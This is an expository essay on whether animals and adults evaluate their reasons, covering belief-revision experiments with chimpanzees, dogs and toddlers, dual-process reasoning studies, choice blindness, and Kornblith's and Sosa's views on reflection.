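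One can notice being unsure without judging a reason. A student who skips an exam question because no answer comes to mind has noticed something about herself, but she hasn't considered whether any evidence is good or bad. An animal may need to notice even less. Carruthers and Ritchie (2012) discuss the possibility that animals learn to use their own hesitation as a cue, looking for more information whenever they hesitate. Jones and Call's chimpanzees were at least sensitive to how good their evidence was. But a chimpanzee that hasn't seen food go into a cup may simply be less drawn to the cup because it only weakly expects food there, without having any opinion about its evidence.

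### Distrusting a source

Melis and Monsó propose a stricter test, in which an animal must come to distrust a source as the office worker distrusts Sam. They regard such distrust as a sign of reflection, even in a creature that cannot speak.

An animal that stops following a bad source might just have grown tired of finding nothing, which would require only some frustration and a series of thoughts about missing food. Melis and Monsó therefore look for an animal that distrusts an unreliable source the first time it meets that source in a new context, while still following a reliable source there.

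Vervet monkeys come close to evaluating their evidence. Cheney and Seyfarth (1988) used hidden loudspeakers to repeatedly play one monkey's "wrr", a call that announces another group, when no other group was around. The listeners soon paid little attention to that monkey's wrrs but still responded fully to everyone else's. They also fairly quickly dismissed the same monkey's "chutter", a call that signals an aggressive encounter with another group. Melis and Monsó think this may count as a change of context, but they admit that the monkeys paid less attention to the chutter rather than ignoring it from the start. Both calls are also about other groups, so the monkeys may have treated them as a single false alarm.

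Takaoka and colleagues (2015) tested dogs in three stages. A person first pointed reliably to whichever of two containers held food, then sometimes pointed to the empty one, and then became reliable again. The dogs tended to follow the pointing in the first two stages but not in the third. They might have been bored by then, so in a second experiment a new person did the pointing in the third stage, and the dogs followed it. Melis and Monsó say this fits the idea that the dogs thought the first person was unreliable and the second was not.

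Their other main example concerns appearances. Krachun and colleagues (2016) offered chimpanzees a large grape behind a lens that made it look small and a small grape behind a lens that made it look large. Every chimpanzee passed this test. Only some passed a test in which a mirror made a group of grapes look more numerous, and one in which filters changed the apparent colour of the boxes. If a chimpanzee took the large grape because it thought the grape only seemed small, it had judged what it saw to be misleading. It might instead have learned the rule "choose the one that looks smaller", but chimpanzees usually need hundreds of trials to learn such rules.

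### The Acquisition Problem

Niederl and Virányi sympathise with this proposal but think that none of these experiments can support it. Ordinarily, someone learns that a source is unreliable by being misled several times. Each disappointment is an overriding defeater, and all involve the same source, the same sort of evidence and the same goal. But a series of disappointments is also what an animal needs to form an association or learn a simple rule. So if an animal learned about the source this way, its later distrust is no better evidence that it judged the source than that it formed an association. Niederl and Virányi call this the Acquisition Problem.

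They rely on Simon Fitzpatrick's principle rather than assuming that the simpler explanation is always better. The principle is that we should not endorse an explanation of an animal's behaviour over a simpler or more sophisticated one unless the evidence gives us reason to prefer it.

The problem is serious for the study of dogs. After the second stage, a dog may have stopped associating this person's pointing with food, or may have come to dislike the person. The third stage involved the same person, gesture and reward, so the dog could carry its association over from the second stage. The dog had no bad experiences with the new person, and dogs generally follow pointing.

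Niederl and Virányi explain the lens experiment in a similar way. After taking the bigger-looking grape a few times and getting the small one, a chimpanzee could have learned to avoid the bigger-looking grape when it was in a box. This is less convincing, because it does not explain why the chimpanzees learned so quickly. Sheba, the chimpanzee who kept pointing to the larger dish of sweets even though this meant losing the larger share, shows how hard chimpanzees can find it to choose what looks like less. Still, a rule that applies only to grapes behind lenses may be easier to learn than Sheba's, and learning quickly does not necessarily require reflection.

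### A direct test with toddlers, dogs and pigs

Melis and Virányi took part in an experiment designed to test for this kind of distrust directly. Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025), in *Nonverbal Rationality?*, studied 36 two-year-old children, 39 dogs and 21 pigs. Two people took turns to indicate which of two screens had a reward behind it. One was always right. The other was right half the time, which in a choice between two places is no help at all. (A person who was always wrong would be as useful as one who was always right, because the subject could go to the other screen.)

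The two people changed the context by switching actions. At first they crouched behind a screen, later they lifted a container above one, and finally a sound came from behind one. The unreliable person's first use of each action was misleading. The researchers expected subjects that had learned from the crouching that he was unreliable to be wary the first time he lifted a container, and to keep trusting the other person.

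None of the three groups distinguished between the two people. When both appeared together at the end, the subjects chose the reliable one in 49.78% of trials. The subjects followed both people less as the experiment went on, and the decline was steepest in the children. Blakey and colleagues suggest that the subjects may have decided that the two people together were an unreliable source, or may just have become less sure what to do. Only the first explanation involves judging a source, so the result doesn't show whether any of the subjects did so.

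The result is also not good evidence that dogs and toddlers can't judge a source to be unreliable. Young children prefer accurate informants in simpler experiments, and this one took about 60 trials. In *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*, Blakey, Melis and colleagues (2025) gave 120 adults a version of the task with videos on a tablet. The adults followed the unreliable person less than the reliable one. But when the two appeared together, the only adults who consistently preferred the reliable person were those who had seen a black cross after each wrong choice, and then the reward in the other place. Adults who had simply found no reward after a wrong choice did not show this preference, although adults can certainly judge a source to be unreliable. A dog or a toddler might also fail because the feedback is too weak.

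### Looking again when evidence conflicts

Researchers can also test whether apes consider their evidence by giving them two pieces of it that conflict. O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022), in *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, tested 18 great apes, 64 three-year-olds and 66 five-year-olds using two boxes with windows in their sides. Each box contained a reward, and one reward looked bigger. After the participant chose a box, the experimenter turned both boxes to reveal a second pair of windows. The rewards looked the same as before in some trials, while in others lenses in the windows made the bigger one look smaller. The participant could then choose again immediately or first look into the boxes from above.

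Apes and five-year-olds looked from above more often when the two views conflicted, but three-year-olds did not. The study included only participants who had shown in warm-up trials that they knew they could look from above, so ignorance of this option does not explain the three-year-olds' failure.

O'Madagain and colleagues recorded which box participants checked first, to test whether the apes had forgotten the first view and were responding only to the second. The second view was identical in both kinds of trial, so a participant thinking only about that view should have checked the same box first in both. But when the two views conflicted, participants were more likely to begin with the box that the second view had counted against, so the earlier belief was apparently still affecting what they did. They also looked exactly where they would find the answer, which O'Madagain and colleagues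 think is hard to explain if hesitation merely triggers a search for food.

O'Madagain and colleagues conclude that the apes were examining the reasons for their beliefs. Melis and Monsó are more cautious, even though the experiment supports their side of the debate. They say that weighing two conflicting pieces of evidence of roughly equal strength need not involve thinking about the evidence itself. An ape that has seen first one reward and then the other look bigger may be torn between two beliefs about the rewards, and looking into the boxes is a sensible way to find out which is true.

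### Five experiments with chimpanzees

In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) went further by varying the strength of the conflicting evidence given to chimpanzees at the Ngamba Island Chimpanzee Sanctuary in Uganda. According to 404 Media's *Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*, between 15 and 23 chimpanzees took part in each of five experiments. In each, they looked for food in a box.

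Fifteen chimpanzees took part in the first two experiments. Each chimpanzee received evidence that food was in one of two boxes and chose a box, then received evidence for the other box and chose again. Strong evidence might be seeing the food through a window, and weak evidence might be hearing something rattle when the experimenter shook the box. The chimpanzees changed their minds more often when the weak evidence came first than when the strong evidence did. In both experiments, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The chimpanzees were not perfectly consistent. Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can’t We?* (2025) reports that rational choices were two or three times as common as others across the experiments.

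Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told Live Science that these results did not explain why the chimpanzees changed their minds, because "you can revise your beliefs without really thinking about the evidence". A chimpanzee might have noticed only the strong evidence. The third experiment tested this possibility with strong evidence for one box, weak evidence for a second and none for a third. The experimenter took away the first box before the chimpanzee could choose. The chimpanzees mostly chose the second, so they must have registered the weak evidence even though better evidence was available.

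The fourth experiment compared repeated evidence with new evidence. Chimpanzees that had already heard a box rattle either heard it rattle again or heard a second piece of food drop into it. They were more likely to switch to that box after the new sound. Schleihauf and colleagues take this to show that chimpanzees distinguish new evidence from repetition. But the new sound could also have made the box more attractive by suggesting that it held more food.

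In the fifth experiment, the researchers tried to undermine evidence the chimpanzees had already used. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, describes this test with 22 chimpanzees. In one version, a chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass and chose that box. The experimenter then revealed a screen, which in some trials had a picture of an apple glued to it. The chimpanzee had seen this picture, not food. In control trials, the screen was transparent. In the other version, a chimpanzee chose a box because it rattled, and the experimenter then showed the chimpanzee either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not.

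The chimpanzees switched to the other box more often after the picture or the stone than after the transparent screen or the leaf. The effect was about as strong for sights as for sounds. According to Scientific American, Engelmann said none of the researchers had thought the chimpanzees could do it. Cathal O'Madagain, who was not involved, told Live Science that this experiment showed a kind of rationality that the first two did not, because the chimpanzees had to keep track of the original information.

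### How a mind could update its beliefs without judging its evidence

Schleihauf and colleagues compared the chimpanzees' choices with a formal model of rational belief revision. SciTechDaily reports that the modelling ruled out two other explanations, that the chimpanzees were favouring the latest clue or reacting to the most obvious one. A model of this kind can be built on Bayes's theorem, which Rescorla used to explain Chrysippus's dog.

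Suppose food is in either box A or box B, and each is equally likely at first. A rattle is three times as likely to come from a box with food as from one without, so it supports that box by 3 to 1. A glimpse of food supports a box by 19 to 1. These numbers are invented, but multiplying the odds is the standard way to combine independent pieces of evidence.

| What the chimpanzee has learned | Odds, A to B | Probability of A |
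|---|---|---|
| A rattle in A | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| A rattle in A, then a glimpse of food in B | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| A glimpse of food in A | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| A glimpse of food in A, then a rattle in B | 19 to 3 | 86% |
| The same, but the glimpse was of a picture | 1 to 3 | 25% |

A chimpanzee that followed these odds would choose A after the rattle, then switch to B after the glimpse. If the glimpse came first, it would stay with its first choice but become slightly less confident in it. A chimpanzee that always followed the latest clue would switch in both cases, which the real chimpanzees did not do.

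The model also fits the fourth experiment. Shaking box B again gives the chimpanzee no new information, so the probability for A stays at 86%. A separate clue favoring B by another 3 to 1 would change the odds to 19 to 9 and lower the probability for A to 68%. A perfect reasoner would still choose A, but an animal whose choices are somewhat erratic would choose B more often than before.

This calculation doesn't require thinking about evidence. A mind could do it by keeping a number for each box, representing how likely the box is to hold the food, and changing the numbers whenever it saw or heard something. The same mind would pass the third experiment, because when the box with the highest number disappeared, the box that had rattled would have the next highest. It could take account of how strong its evidence was without representing anything as evidence, let alone as strong evidence.

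The fifth experiment is harder to explain in this way. Suppose a mind has recorded only that the odds are now 19 to 3. When it learns that it saw a picture, it has to take out the 19 and keep the 3, which it can't do without some record of what the glimpse contributed. This supports O'Madagain's view that the chimpanzees were keeping track of what their choices depended on.

However, keeping track of evidence is not the same as judging it. A man hears drumming on his roof and believes it is raining. He looks out of the window and sees a child spraying the roof with a hose. It may be raining as well, but the noise no longer gives him a reason to think so. To work this out, he only has to think about what made the noise. Similarly, a chimpanzee could think first that an apple was making the noise and then that the stone was. Both thoughts are about things in boxes. Laura Danón, in an abstract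 for a conference of Melis's ARED project, suggests that great apes can revise their beliefs through first-order processes, and this kind of revision may be an example.

Melis and Monsó restrict their argument to evaluative defeaters, but the stone is more like the red lamp that makes a wall look red. It gives the chimpanzee a reason to discount a particular noise, but it doesn't imply that rattles are generally misleading or that the experimenter can't be trusted. So even if the stone undermines the chimpanzee's evidence, Melis and Monsó's argument doesn't establish that responding to it requires reflection. Engelmann thinks the behaviour is very hard to explain without some notion of reflection. That is more plausible for the fifth experiment than for the others, but understanding what makes things rattle might be enough to explain the chimpanzee's response.

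### Undermining or overriding?

Niederl and Virányi doubt that the experiment involved undermining. In a footnote that refers to a manuscript for the details, they say that the chimpanzees received evidence that overrode their earlier evidence, and so made it irrelevant instead of merely casting doubt on it. One way to develop the worry is to imagine a chimpanzee that hears one thing rattling in the box, expects an apple, and then discovers that the thing was a stone. It might conclude that there was no apple in the box, just as the toddler concludes from an empty box that there is no toy.

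Schleihauf and colleagues could answer by pointing to the leaf. A leaf is no more edible than a stone, so if any inedible object had convinced the chimpanzees that the box held no food, they should have switched as often for the leaf. They didn't, so they must have connected the stone with the noise. This answer rules out the crudest version of the objection, but not the possibility that the chimpanzees thought the stone was the only thing that had been rattling, and so the only thing in the box.

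Switching to B doesn't show whether the chimpanzee's evidence for A was undermined or overridden, because it should choose B either way. Undermining the glimpse of food in A leaves a 25% chance that the food is there, since the rattle is still evidence for B, while overriding the glimpse would reduce that chance to almost zero. An experiment could distinguish these cases by giving no evidence for B. A chimpanzee whose evidence for A had been undermined would then be back at 50% and should have no preference, while one that had concluded that A was empty should still choose B. The researchers could also offer the chimpanzee a small, certain reward in exchange for its choice, as Jones and Call did. A chimpanzee at 50% should be much more willing to accept than one that had ruled out A.

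The Acquisition Problem is easier to answer. The experimenter showed the chimpanzees the stone or the picture straight after they had chosen, so they did not need a long series of disappointments to find out that their evidence was bad. They might still have learned over several trials that a stone meant food in the other box, but that rule would not have helped with the picture, and the effect was similar in both versions. The most informative trials would be each animal's first with a stone and first with a picture, before it could have learned either rule.

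### When another ape disagrees

People often discover that they may be wrong because somebody disagrees with them. In a second study, O'Madagain and colleagues tested how 17 apes, 72 three-year-olds and 42 five-year-olds reacted to disagreement. The participant and a partner both watched an experimenter put a reward in one of two boxes. In some trials, the experimenter secretly hid this reward in a hole in the box's floor. The other box already held an identical reward, which the partner saw when she looked inside, so she chose that box. The participant could then look inside before choosing or choose straight away.

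Children of both ages looked more often when the partner had disagreed with them, but the apes did not. This reversed the three-year-olds' result from the first study, in which they had ignored conflicting sights. The apes did watch their partners, since they followed the partner's choice 63% of the time when they had no information of their own and could see that the partner had some. The children did so about 90% of the time.

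*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* reports an experiment in which chimpanzees seemed to take account of disagreement. Each of 22 chimpanzees chose one of two boxes, with or without evidence. A competitor then chose the other, also with or without evidence. The first chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had received evidence, even when it couldn't see what the evidence was. Chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they themselves had it.

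The two findings are compatible. In the 2022 study, the apes had watched the food go into a box, so they had excellent evidence of their own. Suppose this evidence gave odds of 19 to 1 that they were right, and they treated a partner's choice as worth 2 to 1. Disagreement would have reduced their confidence from 95% to about 90%, giving them little reason to look again. An ape that had only guessed would start at 50%, and the same disagreement would bring it down to 33%, so it should change its mind. The studies also measured doubt differently, since apes could show it by looking again in the first study and by switching their choice in the second.

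The new result is fairly weak, though, because a difference of this size would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The comparison also changes two things at once, since the chimpanzee without evidence faces a competitor who has it, while the chimpanzee with evidence faces a competitor who doesn't. Chimpanzees that have only guessed may be more willing to switch regardless of what the competitor knows. To show that they were judging the competitor's evidence, an experiment would need to keep their own evidence the same and vary only the competitor's.

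### Other ways to test for evaluation

Niederl and Virányi suggest two ways around the Acquisition Problem. The first imitates testimony. In the traffic warden example, the visitor distrusted the passer-by because of what the warden told her, without having to be misled repeatedly. An animal can't be told, but it might watch another animal ignore a person's signals before meeting that person itself. If it also ignored the signals, it could not have learned to do so from its own disappointments. However, it might be copying the other animal's behaviour or have picked up its dislike of the person, so researchers would have to exclude these explanations too.

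Their second suggestion is the experiment described earlier, in which an animal chooses between a transparent tunnel and an opaque one. The experiment does not involve evidence, but Niederl and Virányi think undermining defeaters are only one kind of higher-order reason. A higher-order reason is a fact that changes how much another fact counts for or against something. The presence of a competitor is one, because it turns the tunnel's opacity into a reason to use it. Ariane Veit and Niederl have worked out the design for dogs in a manuscript, but they do not seem to have published any results.

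Existing experiments come fairly close. Melis and Monsó describe one by Karg and colleagues (2015), in which chimpanzees preferred to steal food from a container with an opaque lid rather than from one with a lid that looked the same but that they knew was see-through. Huber, van der Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *Canine perspective taking*, let dogs explore a room where a person could see only one of two plates of food. Later, the dogs could not see the person but could hear that she was there. They stole forbidden food from the place where she could not have seen them. Pet dogs have plenty of experience with people who object to stealing, and the tunnel experiment would have to control for this sort of history.

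Melis and Monsó argue that Karg's chimpanzees were evaluating evidence, because they had to consider whether the competitor could tell from seeing a moving hand that they were stealing. A less demanding description is that they considered what the competitor could see. That description would also fit a dog that ran straight into the opaque tunnel. The dog could have chosen the tunnel by thinking about walls, food and a competitor, without thinking that any fact about them was a reason or that another fact strengthened that reason.

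Treating every higher-order reason alike raises a further difficulty, because hunger also changes how much another fact counts. Food at the end of a tunnel is a reason to go in only for an animal that wants food. If responding to such a change were enough for evaluation, any animal that looked for food only when hungry would be evaluating its reasons. Niederl and Virányi could reply that hunger can act on an animal directly, whereas the competitor matters only because its presence changes how much the tunnel's walls count. But then the animal's grasp of that connection would be what makes its response an evaluation, and the experiment would have to show that the animal understood it as a connection between reasons and not just as a fact about who can see through what.

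## How well can adults state and judge the reasons they respond to?

Researchers can ask an adult why she believes something, which they can't do with a dog or a chimpanzee. But her answer is useful only if it describes what led her to the belief. Bill said he thought the railway strike was off because of a radio report, but he might have believed it because he had a train to catch. Experiments suggest that adults sometimes respond to reasons without being able to state them, and that the reasons they do give sometimes played no part in their response.

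### Doubting an answer without knowing why

Suppose a psychologist has short descriptions of 995 women and five men, and picks one at random. It describes Jo, who is 23, is finishing an engineering degree, and spends Friday nights out with friends, listening to loud music and drinking beer. Most people think Jo is more likely to be a man. But before anyone read the description, the odds were 199 to 1 that Jo was a woman. Even if the description were 20 times as likely to fit a man as a woman, the odds would still be about 10 to 1 in favor of a woman.

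In *Biased but in Doubt*, De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011) gave 247 students six problems of this kind. In three, the description conflicted with the numbers by suggesting the smaller group, as Jo's does. In the other three, it suggested the larger group, so the stereotype and the numbers favoured the same answer. The students got 20% of the conflicting problems right and 95% of the others. After each problem, they rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. They were about 10 percentage points less confident on the conflicting problems, and the drop was just as large when they had answered wrongly.

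In an earlier study, De Neys and Glumicic asked people to think aloud while solving such problems. Those who followed the stereotype hardly ever mentioned the sizes of the groups, but the confidence ratings suggest that the sizes affect such people anyway.

A second experiment, with 147 students, tested a different mistake. One problem described a man who was punctual, unimaginative and good at mathematics, and asked whether he was more likely to play in a rock band or to be an accountant who plays in a rock band. The second answer can't be more likely, because everyone it describes also plays in a rock band. Students answered 24% of problems like this correctly, compared with 96% when the simpler option fitted the description. Confidence again fell by about 10 points.

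Younger people seem to have less of this doubt. When De Neys and colleagues gave both kinds of problem to schoolchildren, conflict lowered confidence by 10 points among 126 pupils with an average age of 16, but by only 4 points among 109 pupils with an average age of 13.

De Neys and colleagues conclude that adults know, at least implicitly, that their intuitive answers are questionable. But the ratings can be explained without this knowledge. Someone who combined the description with the group sizes, but gave the description too much weight, would also be less confident when the two conflicted. They would be working like the hypothetical chimpanzee that keeps a number for each box. On either interpretation, the students responded to a reason that people who give the same answers rarely mention, but they doubted their own reasoning only on the first.

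### Right answers without a justification

People can also reach the right answer before they can explain it. *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023) reviews experiments in which people answer each problem twice. They first give the first answer that comes to mind, usually under time pressure or while keeping something unrelated in memory. Then they see the problem again and can think for as long as they like.

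In a well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people are asked what the ball costs. The correct answer is 5 cents, though 10 cents is tempting. People whose final answer was correct had often given it as their first answer too, whereas psychologists had expected them to start with 10 cents and then correct themselves. In a large study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll that De Neys cites, limiting people's ability to deliberate reduced their accuracy on a range of such problems only from 62% to 52%.

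How much deliberation contributes depends on the task. *The smart intuitor* found that cognitive capacity correlated more strongly with giving a correct first answer (0.44) than with correcting a wrong one (0.22). In *Intuition and Deliberation in Fluid Intelligence Tests*, which used abstract puzzles, people reached most of their correct final answers by correcting themselves, though over 20% of the good reasoners were consistently right the first time.

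People who are right immediately often struggle to say why, but De Neys reports that they could usually justify the same answer after deliberating. In *System 2 and Cognitive transparency*, Beauvais, Voudouri and colleagues (2024) tested this with 300 people in three studies. Participants answered some problems quickly and others at leisure, but always had unlimited time to justify their answers. In two of the three studies, they gave sound justifications for correct answers more often when they had answered at leisure. The difficulty of justifying quick answers was therefore not merely due to a lack of time to explain them.

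Deliberation does not guarantee a good explanation either. In *Adieu Bias*, people trained in three reasoning tasks correctly justified 105 of their 170 correct answers (62%). An untrained group correctly justified 64 of 96 (67%). These figures may underestimate how many answers people could have justified, because they could choose "I guessed" or "gut feeling" without typing an explanation.

De Neys suggests that people learn some solutions so well that the answers come automatically, and compares this to multiplication. An adult knows at once that three tens are 30, but if someone asks her why, she may have to go back to adding ten and ten and ten. There is little direct evidence for this suggestion yet. If it is right, some quick answers depend on reasoning that the person could once have explained, which would make them unlike anything the toddler does.

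### Logic or surface features?

People can quickly give a correct answer without responding to the reason that makes it correct. Psychologists disagree about whether people's intuitions about arguments track logic or a more superficial feature that often goes with it. Much of the evidence for "logical intuitions" comes from experiments like the one by Handley and colleagues described earlier, in which validity interfered with judgements about believability.

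Ghasemi, Handley and Stephens (2025), in *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?*, propose that people respond to whether the parts of an argument match. Four arguments about last night's rain show how they separate matching from validity:

| Argument | Valid? | Do the parts match? |
|---|---|---|
| If it rained, the streets are wet. It rained. So the streets are wet. | Yes | Yes |
| If it rained, the streets are dry. It rained. So the streets are wet. | No | No |
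| If it rained, the streets are wet. The streets are wet. So it rained. | No | Yes |
| If it stayed dry, the streets are wet. The streets are wet. So it rained. | No | No |

The third argument is a fallacy, because someone may have washed the streets. A person sensitive only to validity would treat it like the fourth argument, while one sensitive only to matching would treat it like the first.

In the first experiment, 202 students judged whether conclusions were valid or whether they were believable. When they judged believability, they accepted the conclusions of valid arguments an estimated 48 percentage points more often than those of the corresponding invalid ones. But they also accepted the conclusions of fallacies with matching parts 46 points more often than those of fallacies without them. Validity itself therefore seemed to make almost no difference to these judgments.

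Ghasemi and colleagues then taught the students some logic. If students had been using logic even when they judged believability, learning to recognise fallacies should have changed those judgements too. The second experiment tested this most clearly, giving 130 students more thorough training in simpler arguments. The effect of matching on fallacies fell from 93 points to 21 when they judged validity, but did not clearly change when they judged believability. However, the effect in this experiment was larger for arguments that differed in validity than for those that differed only in matching (72 points against 55), so logic may have had a small influence of its own.

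Kosourikhina and Handley (2025), in *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, raised a similar doubt about confidence ratings. They analysed 94 students' answers to valid arguments and common fallacies. With valid arguments, the students' average confidence fell from 76 to 69 when the conclusion was unbelievable, as De Neys would predict. With fallacies, logic and belief conflict when the conclusion is believable, but confidence then rose from 66 to 72 rather than falling.

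This makes sense if the fallacies seemed valid to the students. To check, Kosourikhina and Handley gave them seven seconds to judge each argument, and used nonsense words so that belief could not help them. The students accepted 73% of the valid arguments and 66% of the fallacies, a difference that could be due to chance. Their confidence apparently depended on whether a conclusion seemed to follow rather than whether it actually followed.

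Matching can't explain the results about Jo as easily, because nothing in her description resembles the numbers 995 and 5. *Exploring Logical Intuition in Base-Rate Problems Using the Instructional Manipulation Paradigm* supports De Neys, concluding that people can intuitively grasp the logical structure of such problems. The evidence from the accountant problem is less secure. Kosourikhina and Handley cite an argument that its two options are closer in probability in the conflicting version, which could make people less sure for reasons unrelated to logic.

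The best evidence that adults respond to reasons they can't state comes from problems about probability, because in the experiments with if-then arguments, people mostly seem to have responded to a surface feature. A student who relies only on matching accepts a conclusion whether or not the premises support it, just as the frog snaps at black spots that aren't flies.

### Giving reasons that played no part

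*Telling More than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers looked at four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the researchers asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it might have affected their choice when asked directly.

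Confabulation is sincerely giving an explanation that has no basis in what happened. The shoppers may not have done this. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, pointed out that people probably examined the stockings from left to right. A shopper who switched her choice to each new pair unless it seemed worse than the one before would usually end up choosing the pair on the far right. Position would then have affected the order of her comparisons but would not have been her reason for choosing. If she said she chose the last pair because it seemed better made, she might have been right about her reason even though the pair was no better made than the others.

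The choice-blindness experiments avoid this problem. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed immediately in only about 13% of these trials. The figure was no more than 26% even when it included participants who said afterwards that they had suspected something.

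Most of the others explained a choice they had not made. Some mentioned details that could not have influenced them, such as earrings that appeared only in the photograph they had rejected. The researchers compared these explanations with those that people gave for their real choices, and found them similarly detailed, emotional and certain.

Hall, Johansson and colleagues found similar results outside the laboratory. In 2010, they asked 180 supermarket customers to compare two jams or two teas and then secretly swapped the samples. The customers detected no more than a third of the swaps. In 2012, 160 people rated statements about moral questions in a questionnaire, and the researchers then reversed the meaning of two of the statements. When the participants explained their ratings, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of what they had originally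 said.

These experiments involve a failure of memory as well as a failure to report reasons. Someone who has forgotten which of two similar faces she chose may look at the photograph in her hand and say what she likes about it. Her answer would be a fair account of why someone might choose that face, but she wrongly assumes that it explains her own choice. Forgetting is a weaker excuse in the moral questionnaire, because people generally expect to remember their position on a moral question.

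Careful questioning can also make people much better at noticing that their choice has been swapped. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces, but interviewed some participants in detail about how they had chosen before asking them to explain their choice. Participants detected 80% of the swaps after these interviews, compared with about a third without them. So people may have more access to how they choose than they show when a stranger asks them for a quick reason.

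The experiments show that a fluent and sincere explanation can be false, and that the person giving it may not be able to tell, but not that people never respond to the reasons they give. If nobody has swapped the jars, a customer who calls the grapefruit jam too bitter is probably right about why she rejected it. The similarity between true and false explanations suggests that people may produce both in the same way, perhaps by working out what would make sense of their choice. People often choose things for sensible reasons, so this method would often give the correct answer.

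### Kornblith's case against relying on reflection

Kornblith thinks that when people explain why they believe or decided something, they always reconstruct their reasoning unconsciously, even though they seem to observe it directly. They appear rational in the reconstruction whether or not they were, so he concludes that their explanations are no evidence that they were rational. He does not doubt that people's beliefs and decisions are often rational.

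Along with Nisbett and Wilson's work, he cites experiments in which a typeface affected people's opinion of scientific abstracts, a smell affected their moral judgements, and words such as "rude" affected how they saw strangers. Psychologists have since struggled to reproduce some findings of this kind, so this part of his evidence is weaker than it once seemed.

In *On Reflection* (2012), Kornblith used similar evidence against the idea that people should make their beliefs more trustworthy by reflecting on them. He argued that this idea threatens a regress, and that reflection is itself a psychological process that can be as unreliable as the processes it is supposed to check. A person who reviews her beliefs and approves nearly all of them may become more confident without becoming more accurate.

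Suppose a woman has 100 beliefs, of which 80 are true. She reviews them all and keeps 90% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones. She now has 90 beliefs, and 72 of them are true, so her accuracy is still 80%. But she will probably feel surer of the beliefs she kept, because they passed a review.

Now suppose that she approves 80% of the true beliefs and 40% of the false ones. She keeps 64 true beliefs and 8 false ones, which raises her accuracy to 89%. Yet she judged only 76 of her 100 beliefs correctly, so her reviews were less reliable than whatever gave her the beliefs in the first place. This means that Kornblith can't show reflection to be useless just by showing that it makes more mistakes than the processes it checks. He has to show that it approves false beliefs about as readily as true ones. (The woman also gave up 16 true beliefs, which may or may not have been worth it.)

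Reflection sometimes makes people's judgements worse. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, asked students to rate five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who just tasted the jams correlated fairly well with those of expert tasters, at 0.55. Among students who first wrote down their reasons for liking or disliking each jam, the correlation was only 0.11. Perhaps they wrote down what was easy to describe and then rated the jams to fit. This result may not apply to jurors, because it's much harder to say what makes a jam taste good than what is wrong with a witness's testimony.

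Some evidence also suggests that reflection turns into mere approval when doubt is mild. In an experiment described in PsyPost's *Why thinking hard feels bad*, people who felt only mild doubt about an answer tended to think briefly, find a justification for the answer and keep it. Those who felt intense doubt thought for longer and were more likely to change their minds. If this is typical, people reflect least critically on the beliefs that already seem right to them, which are the ones that most need checking.

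People also tend to trust deliberation for its own sake. According to PsyPost's *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones*, De Neys found that people preferred a deliberate thinker to an intuitive one even when they knew both were right 95% of the time. This fits Kornblith's suspicion that philosophers value reflection partly because of how it looks.

However, looking for reasons can change what people conclude as well as how they defend it. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, some participants judged 48 moral dilemmas while thinking about reasons that would justify their answers, and others followed their first reaction. Those who thought about reasons gave more weight to moral norms, though the study doesn't show that their judgements were better.

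Kornblith also thinks it is premature to base an account of rationality on what deliberation feels like, because theories of how the mind works disagree about whether beliefs come from processes that follow arguments. If Jerry Fodor was right that people think in a language-like code with built-in rules of inference, their beliefs may come from processes that follow the steps of an argument. Connectionists instead explain thinking by networks of associations, and Philip Johnson-Laird explains it by mental models of situations. On either of these views, Kornblith says, rational belief can't depend on inner processes that follow arguments in the traditional way. None of these theories has enough support to settle the matter.

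This argument is persuasive about the processes in people's brains, but less so about their reasons. A juror may truthfully say that she changed her mind because the second witness was only repeating the first, even if nothing in her brain resembles an argument with premises and a conclusion. Her explanation is about her as a person, and it could be true whichever theory explains how she changed her mind.

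### Sosa and Boghossian on what reflection adds

Ernest Sosa explains two kinds of knowledge by comparing belief with archery. A shot is apt if it hits the target because of the archer's skill, and not because a lucky gust of wind blew the arrow back on course. A belief is apt if it is true because of the believer's competence. Sosa calls apt belief animal knowledge. Reflective knowledge also requires an apt belief that the first belief is apt.

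As Kornblith explains, Sosa makes a related distinction between two kinds of belief. When Kornblith walks across campus thinking about his seminar, he steers around students looking at their phones. Sosa would call Kornblith's beliefs about where the students are "implicit and merely functional". Sosa thinks people show their rational nature most fully in conscious judgements, such as Kornblith's judgements about what to teach.

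Confabulation is consistent with Sosa's account. A person who is wrong about why she believes something may still have animal knowledge, but she lacks an apt belief about how she came to believe it. If people are often wrong about their reasons, reflective knowledge of this sort is rarer than they suppose. Kornblith asks what makes reflective knowledge better than animal knowledge when people do have it.

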